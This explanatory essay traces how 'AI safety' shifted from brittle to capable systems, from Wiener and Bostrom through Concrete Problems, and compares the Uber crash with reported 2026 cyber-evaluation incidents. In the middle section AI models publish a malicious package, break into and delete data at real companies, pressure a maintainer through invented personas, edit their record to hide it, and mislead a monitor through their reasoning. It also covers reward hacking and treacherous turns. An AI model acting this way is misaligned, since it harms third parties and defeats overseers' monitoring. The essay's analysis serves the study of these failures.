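# How the Meaning of AI Safety Changed as AI Systems Became Capable

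## What "AI safety" referred to before 2016

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Around 2016, technical papers that used the term dealt largely with systems that failed because they could not do their tasks reliably, such as a household robot that knocks things over or an image classifier that confidently mislabels an unfamiliar picture. As of 2026, the term mostly refers to work on systems capable enough to do serious harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals nobody intended.

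AI safety research only partly followed the shift from brittle AI systems to capable ones. Capable systems still fail in brittle ways, and some of the people who gave the field its vocabulary had very powerful machines in mind from the start, in a few cases decades before anyone could build one. Separating the ways an AI system can do harm helps show where the research did follow that shift.

### Three kinds of failure

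A *competence failure* is harm that occurs because a system cannot do its task reliably. For example, a delivery robot, whose job includes avoiding people, might hit a woman in a dark coat one evening because its software does not register her as a person.

Another of the company's robots detects every pedestrian. Its developers trained it with a score that increased with delivery speed, and over thousands of practice runs it learned to earn an excellent score by cutting through playgrounds and driving straight at people who will probably jump aside. This is *misalignment*, in which a system competently pursues something its developers or users did not intend.

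*Misuse* means that a person uses a working system to do harm, as when a customer loads a robot with explosives and sends it to a neighbour's door.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure can fail to help with another, or make it worse. Better cameras would have saved the woman in the dark coat. They would not protect the children in the playground, because the speeding robot already sees them, and they would make the bomb more likely to reach its address.

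An accident can result from both a competence failure and misalignment. Suppose the robot that hit the woman had also learned, from the same scoring, to take corners at full speed whenever it detected nobody. It would have stopped in time if it had been moving at walking pace or if its detection had been good. An investigator who had to blame either the poor detection (a competence failure) or the speeding (misalignment) would explain the collision incorrectly.

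### Trying to do the right thing and being good at it

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, later distinguished misalignment from error by defining alignment in terms of a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to get what H wanted and was mistaken about what that was. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

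An aligned system can still do a great deal of damage by misunderstanding an instruction or missing a side effect. Christiano accepted this and deliberately left such errors out of his definition of alignment, because he thought many of them were less urgent and expected them to need different techniques. Some readers objected to that choice. One asked about a system that infers a person's wishes from her behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are poor, it may form an entirely wrong picture of her wishes and act on it. Its behaviour may look the same whether it is trying to help her and failing or pursuing something else.

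Christiano described the definition as "extremely imprecise" and admitted that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine. He thought the motive could not simply be inferred from the training objective, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not set out to maximise it. Still, a rough test for the delivery robots is to ask what would change if someone corrected their information. A robot that crosses the playground because its map shows a footpath there would stop once the company fixed the map, while the robot that learned to pursue speed would keep crossing.

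Christiano added that the question may not mean anything at very low levels of ability, as with an assistant that cannot recognise or communicate with H at all. Many of the AI systems of 2015 were near that level, which is probably one reason people who worried about alignment then had so little to experiment on. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the narrower name "intent alignment" and kept the definition.

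### From Wiener to *Superintelligence*

The worry about capable machines with the wrong aims is much older than the phrase "AI safety". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal *Science*. He rejected the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who had written them. Wiener argued that a machine that surpasses its designers in this way may be both effective and dangerous.

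Wiener's examples are machines that follow their instructions exactly. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine learns its strategy from a war game whose rules for victory don't match the country's interests, so it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener thought the danger arose when people conveyed their purpose incompletely and the machine acted too fast for them to notice and intervene. In such a case, he wrote, they had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. He was describing what is now called misalignment, at a time when the best chess programs played at the level of a fair amateur.

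For the next forty years the subject stayed mostly speculative. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it through I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky at first hoped to build a powerful AI himself and make it "Friendly", his term for generally benevolent and beneficial to humanity. The institute later shifted its focus from building such a system to the dangers of one, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

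*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states that its first author, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form "AI Safety" in 2010. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) According to the paper, the usual names before then were "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI". The paper concedes that others may have used the phrase informally, and a footnote cites a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title.

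Yampolskiy borrowed the name of safety engineering, the older discipline that reduces the risk of harm from aircraft, industrial plants and vehicles to an acceptable level. But his *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* challenged researchers to build intelligent systems that could prove their own safety "even under recursive" self-improvement, that is, while repeatedly rewriting themselves. In this early use, the phrase "AI safety" already referred to hypothetical machines far more advanced than any in operation.

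It did not point only there. The 2016 paper includes a timeline of sixteen AI failures, and most of them are competence failures: a false nuclear alarm in 1983, an email tool that wrote unsuitable replies, a patrol robot that ran into a child. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw from the list the rule that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Yet the list also contains a 1982 program, built to make discoveries, that discovered how to cheat. Elsewhere in the paper there is a learning system that rode a bicycle in circles around its target and another that paused a game so as never to lose it. These are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture, and they belong with misalignment. Hacking and other deliberate harm are left off the list, but the authors judge an AI that someone has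 made malevolent on purpose to be the most dangerous type of all. So one paper files competence failure, misalignment and misuse under a single name. (Its claim of an exponential trend in failures is weaker. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, which may reflect press attention as much as anything.)

Writers sometimes conflated different kinds of failure in a single sentence. Yampolskiy (2012) observed in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* that "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense". Distinguishing two reasons a machine might turn a careless instruction into a disaster resolves the paradox. The machine may not know what people would have wanted, or it may be able to work that out but have no goal that depends on it. Only the lack of knowledge would shrink as the machine became more intelligent.

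Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built an argument on this difference in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted online in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines how the coming decades might unfold. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the controlling AI. Engineers build smarter systems, accidents become less frequent, and everyone reasonably concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. Bostrom concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

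Bostrom calls this reversal the "treacherous turn", and it can happen even if the AI was not plotting from the beginning. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will at first give helpful answers and earn money, because those are the only means it has. Once it is capable enough, it may find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain meets the goal more fully. This is a thought experiment, and Bostrom had no system to test it on. But if he is right, success in fixing competence failures is poor evidence that misalignment is under control, and may even mislead people.

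### The research priorities of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". Its signatories included leading mainstream AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. The AI profession's association printed the letter in its magazine. According to an editor's note there, the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, many of them from the association's Fellows.

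*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a longer document, described possible research. It divided the research into short-term and long-term parts and used the same four technical headings in both.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving properties of self-driving cars | Proving properties of systems that modify themselves |
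| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal | Agents that manipulate their own reward signals |
| Security | How to prevent manipulation by unauthorised parties | Cyberattacks on critical systems | Containers for an AI that might itself behave badly |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Handing a vehicle back to its driver | Systems that avoid shutdown because it would end their task |

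The section on validity explains most exactly how things go wrong. Russell and colleagues note that a proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For a delivery robot, φ might be that its cameras can pick out anyone on the pavement from ten metres away, and ψ that it stops before touching anyone. Even if the proof is flawless, the robot can still do harm when φ is false. If the cameras fail to pick out a woman in a dark coat on an unlit street and the robot hits her, that is the competence failure described earlier.

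Or the robot may satisfy ψ and still behave badly, because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. It empties its container on the floor, cleans up the same dirt and repeats.

They also describe a case that combines the two faults, in which the system satisfies ψ but φ is false, and the harm would not have occurred if φ had been true. Suppose ψ requires the delivery robot to travel at full speed wherever the path is clear, and φ is the assumption that pavements are wide. On a narrow pavement, the robot meets the requirement by travelling at full speed, and someone ends up in the road. No proof can rule this out in advance, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

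Misuse fits less clearly into the scheme. Security covers outsiders who tamper with a system, but not a paying customer who sends a robot to do harm. The closest the document comes to covering such a customer is a question in its section on law and ethics about whether autonomous weapons might become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. The same section also covers privacy, and the one before it covers unemployment and inequality. In 2015, a single agenda still included both the harms of AI in everyday use and the possible loss of control over superintelligent machines.

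Russell and colleagues justified the long-term half as something like insurance. They argued only that few people could be confident the chance of machines surpassing humans was negligible, not that it was likely to happen soon. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They also reported that a panel of the AI association in 2008–09 had been sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, though it too wanted more research.

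### Too stupid or too competent

The concerns under this agenda could differ widely. In 2015, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, told the campus newspaper that the problem with machines at this stage was not that they might get too smart and take over, but that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." His department, UW CSE, repeated the remark on 30 April in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

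Stephen Hawking made the other in October, in written answers to Reddit users, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints with the questions. A teacher of AI had written that the real danger was "edge case unpredictability", the same as in any complex code that people do not fully understand, which is close to what Domingos had said. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresented the issue but disagreed about the danger: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He wrote that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He compared this to someone building a hydroelectric dam, who floods the ants in the valley without bearing them any grudge.

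Hawking used "competence" to mean ability, so the risk he described was misalignment in a very able system, the opposite of a competence failure. He was also discussing a different period from Domingos, who was speaking about the software of 2015. When another user asked Hawking whether his warnings concerned current developments or the distant future, he chose the future. The two men's remarks are compatible, and people who accepted both had reason to sign the same letter. Hawking signed it, as did Dan Weld, who appeared beside Domingos in the newspaper and also thought that fears of a takeover were exaggerated.

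### Why the name was so broad

The breadth may have been partly deliberate. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, belongs to the community of people who think AI might cause human extinction. As he remembers it, "AI safety" came into use around 2015 as an effort to make that concern legitimate by widening the subject to include matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example of the broader usage is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. This is his own view of what happened, and he does not say who made the decision.

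There is decent circumstantial evidence for this. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recall that outsiders had regarded the field as science fiction or pseudoscience, so the community had a reputation to repair. In an interview titled *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom hoped that the people who build AI and the people who worry about it would become one community. He feared that developers who felt "painted as villains" would close ranks and deny any risk. According to a press report in early 2015, Max Tegmark circulated the open letter to find common ground between signatories who feared superintelligence and others, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was maligning their field. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter, and such matters come up only in the second half of the longer document. When Hawking's answers came out, one donor to Yudkowsky's institute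 celebrated online that AI risk had gone mainstream.

But the words "AI safety" do not appear in the letter either. The letter is good evidence that somebody wanted a broad coalition, but weaker evidence about why people chose this name. The name was also in use earlier. In Noema's 2014 interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, the interviewer mentions an "AI safety and ethics review board" at Google after its purchase of DeepMind. The everyday sense of safety also has its own history, which did not depend on a cover story. In a 1994 paper that Russell and colleagues quote, Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous software agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

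The more serious difficulty for Krueger's account is that the organisers may have believed what they wrote. If the same four headings apply to a vacuum cleaner and to a superintelligence, a broad name is accurate, even if it also makes the field more respectable. Letters and drafts from 2014 and 2015 could settle the matter. They would support Krueger if they showed the organisers discussing which name would sound less alarming, and count against him if the organisers discussed only whether the technical problems of simple systems carried over to much more capable ones.

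Publication counts cannot show whether AI safety grew for ordinary reasons or because people deliberately broadened the term. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 and found strong growth since 2015. They attributed most of it to near-term applications in areas such as transport and medicine, while long-term topics such as reward hacking drew less attention. However, they searched for subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability and then classed the results as AI safety, so many of the authors they counted may never have used the phrase. Their method does show how much some researchers were willing to put under the name by 2020, but a successful attempt to broaden the term would have had the same result.

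On this evidence, Krueger is probably right about one motive among several. If so, the later shift of "AI safety" towards very capable systems was partly a return to what the people who promoted the name in 2015 had in mind. It would not have been a return for everyone. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, called his own work "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety", a narrower term that others had popularised to undo the broadening of "AI safety".

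## Two investigations: the 2018 Uber crash and the 2026 intrusions by AI agents

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Between July and September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests it had intended as simulations. The car failed to identify what was in front of it, whereas the Claude models were very good at breaking into systems but attacked the wrong ones. The organisations that ran the tests made much the same mistakes in both cases.

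### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and determines their probable cause, but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's sensor logs and camera footage, and on the phone records of the operator, an Uber employee who sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

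The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The pedestrian wore a dark coat, like the woman in the delivery-robot example, but the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her from then on but never identified her as a pedestrian.

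| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
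| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The software used an object's recent movement and the usual goal of objects in its class to predict where it would go. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of movement. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted each time that she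 would either stay still or travel along the next lane.

The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. In others, it describes software that could recognise pedestrians anywhere but did not predict that they would cross in the middle of a block. The second account fits the technical description better. Either way, Uber knew that people jaywalk, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

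The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alarm alerted her when it began. The software then checked whether braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision. It would brake that hard if so, and otherwise would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

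The Volvo also had factory-installed emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking on. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a real car with a dummy and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

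The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber had made that failure likely. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely looked at the video Uber recorded of its operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers. The division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The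 NTSB listed these failings as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Break-ins during a simulation

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. In the tests that went wrong, a model had to find a secret, called the flag, on another machine in a fictional company's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had left off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the tested models' full ability.

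Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but the model took it as a sign of staging.

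Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four runs, and in at least one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. The model recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

An unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then investigated whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

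In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it looked for other ways to find the flag and broke into a third party's machine.

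The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, found a case of its own on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools.

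Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI was the first to disclose one, on 21 July. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later paused some of its training and revised its safety rules. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe further cases.

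### Correcting the system's information

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. It now described two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

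The NTSB also received an unreliable account from the car's operator, who said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not. No such log exists for what a language model believes, so Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence they saw, and measured how often they still attacked.

These experiments are close to the rough test for the delivery robots, which was to correct a system's information and see whether its behaviour changes. Uber's car passed this test in simulation. When Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Her death resulted from a competence failure, made worse by people who had decided in advance to limit what the car would do in an emergency.

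Opus 4.7 mostly passes too. It had already identified the company as real, so adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference. Statements about permission had a much larger effect. With the evidence unchanged, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This looks like a misjudgment about authorisation, and a careless one, because the model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays, but when researchers asked who had granted it permission, it answered every time that no one had.

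The research model repeated its error fairly consistently, wrongly concluding that the internet was fake in 75% of replays of its deliberation. Its decision to stop, which Anthropic had welcomed in July as a sign that newer models behave better, turned out to be mostly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when researchers told it that it could quit without penalty if the environment was broken, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. Much of its conduct therefore resulted from the test not offering a way to quit.

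Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled what it saw as real in about 1% of its steps. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because Anthropic had told the model in the run, but not the other copies, that there was no internet, which gave it a reason to doubt the evidence.

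The objection does not apply to a second experiment. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, researchers gave it much stronger evidence that the internet it was using was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had been honestly mistaken, better evidence should have made it more cautious.

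Only telling the model outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

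*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in AISI's replays of its own case, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate at which it attacked, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic, by contrast, found that a flat statement worked. The exercises were different, and the timing of the information may matter as much as its content, since a reminder can lose half its effect within three turns. But a lack of information does not explain why a system attacks just as often when it knows the victim is real and can say that the act is harmful.

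These results support Anthropic's revised judgment for Mythos 5, though the misalignment was narrow. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond finding the flag and no attempt to hide anything. In that respect the model resembles the speeding delivery robot. AISI's case was worse because it included deception, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called "a severe form of dishonesty".

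The models also made ordinary mistakes. Mythos 5 took the correct date as proof that it was in a fake world, which is the kind of error a brittle system makes. This error was dangerous because Mythos 5 was capable enough to act on it for many hours, whereas the Uber car's mistakes were dangerous because the car was driving at 44 mph.

Poor containment explains how the models reached strangers' computers, but not why they attacked them once they were there. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, described OpenAI's case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. At OpenAI, however, the models broke through the containment themselves.

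### Safeguards switched off and nobody watching

The organisations' mistakes changed much less between 2018 and 2026. In both years, they had turned off a working safeguard for a test and had a technical reason for doing so. Volvo's braking would probably have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. Anthropic later ran the filters from its released models on the records of its three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three.

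In both years, the organisations also had the means to notice trouble but did not use them. Uber's cameras recorded its operators, but hardly anyone checked on them. Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to step in, but nobody was monitoring them live. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and did not find the January break-in until August. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, and a general security alarm caught it three days later.

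Earlier success made people less careful. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models became more capable.

One of Anthropic's decisions fairly closely resembles Uber's choice to suppress braking so that false alarms would not make the car lurch. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and staff found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the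 model's unusual misalignment, though it did not find a single root cause.

### Repairs and responsibility

Some of the fixes are the same in both cases. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and set up a safety department. Anthropic and AISI tightened their control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

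Other repairs have no equivalent in the Uber case. Uber's engineers could rewrite the rules that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history and delayed braking. Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence didn't come from a rule that someone wrote, so Anthropic has to train it out and then measure whether it is gone. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more of the tasks that teach restraint. The resulting model showed much less biased reasoning than the released one.

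Monitoring is also harder when the system's written reasoning can mislead the monitor, which can't happen with a camera pointed at a distracted driver. Anthropic tested an AI monitor, built mainly to catch sabotage, on the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

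The newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. In a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, and good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it would treat a real third party.

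The two sets of findings differ most on responsibility. The NTSB was independent of Uber, had a mandate from Congress and could direct its recommendations at regulators as well as the company. It criticised the federal road safety agency for relying on voluntary safety reports, which only 16 developers had submitted, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. It also recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing. The detailed findings of 2026 came from the organisations that had run the tests. Anthropic said in July that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude is commendable, but it leaves Anthropic to decide what went wrong. Anthropic changed its mind within six weeks, which shows how much can depend on that decision.

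Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, that gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI also planned a METR review. Both arrangements require the consent of the organisation under review, whereas car makers cannot refuse an investigation. Accidents have continued even so, and in 2026 the NTSB was investigating a collision in which a self-driving Waymo car hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries.

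## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five safety problems that their colleagues could start experimenting on immediately. They illustrated all five with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, counted the paper among the foundational texts of an increasingly experimental field.

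Only two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" come mainly from a lack of ability, though the paper's cleaning robot example makes it easy to remember the paper as one about clumsy machines.

### What counted as an accident

Amodei and colleagues considered only accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". This excludes misuse, such as a customer sending a robot to a neighbour's door with explosives, because the harm is intended. They also set aside privacy, fairness, security, and economic and military effects, though they supported work on them. The 2015 research priorities document had covered most of these subjects together.

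"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why it says so little about superintelligence. Extreme scenarios had dominated the public discussion of accidents, and its six authors thought that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. Yet they expected the same problems to become more important as AI became more capable. This bears on Krueger's claim that people broadened "AI safety" to make a fear of extinction respectable. They did choose a modest framing on purpose, but they gave their reason openly and seem to have believed that the problems of simple systems would carry over to powerful ones.

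### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The paper sorts the problems by where in the design process the fault arises.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective is wrong |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | The objective is right, but checking it often costs too much |
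| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The objective is right, but the learning goes badly |
| Distribution shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor | The objective is right, but the learning goes badly |

*Side effects* occur when an objective leaves out something the designers care about. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room gets no penalty for breaking a vase in its path. Its designers could add one, but they would also have to remember to penalize damage to the walls and electrical sockets. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment, and found a flaw in each version.

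The simplest penalty is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. A robot that keeps this distance small will also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

Another idea is to penalise the robot for having too much influence. The best-known measure, *empowerment*, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future state. By this measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts for at most one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

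*Reward hacking* has several causes. A robot can measure how clean an office is only through its own imperfect sensors, so it can get a better reading by blocking them. A measure may also stop reflecting the designer's goal once a system optimizes hard for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, if a designer notices that a robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

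The most alarming cause of reward hacking is that something physical, such as a sensor, a chip or a person, has to compute the reward. A capable enough agent could tamper with the sensor. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues suggested deliberately planting weaknesses as trip wires, which would expose a system that exploited them, but warned that a very capable agent might recognise the trip wires and cheat elsewhere.

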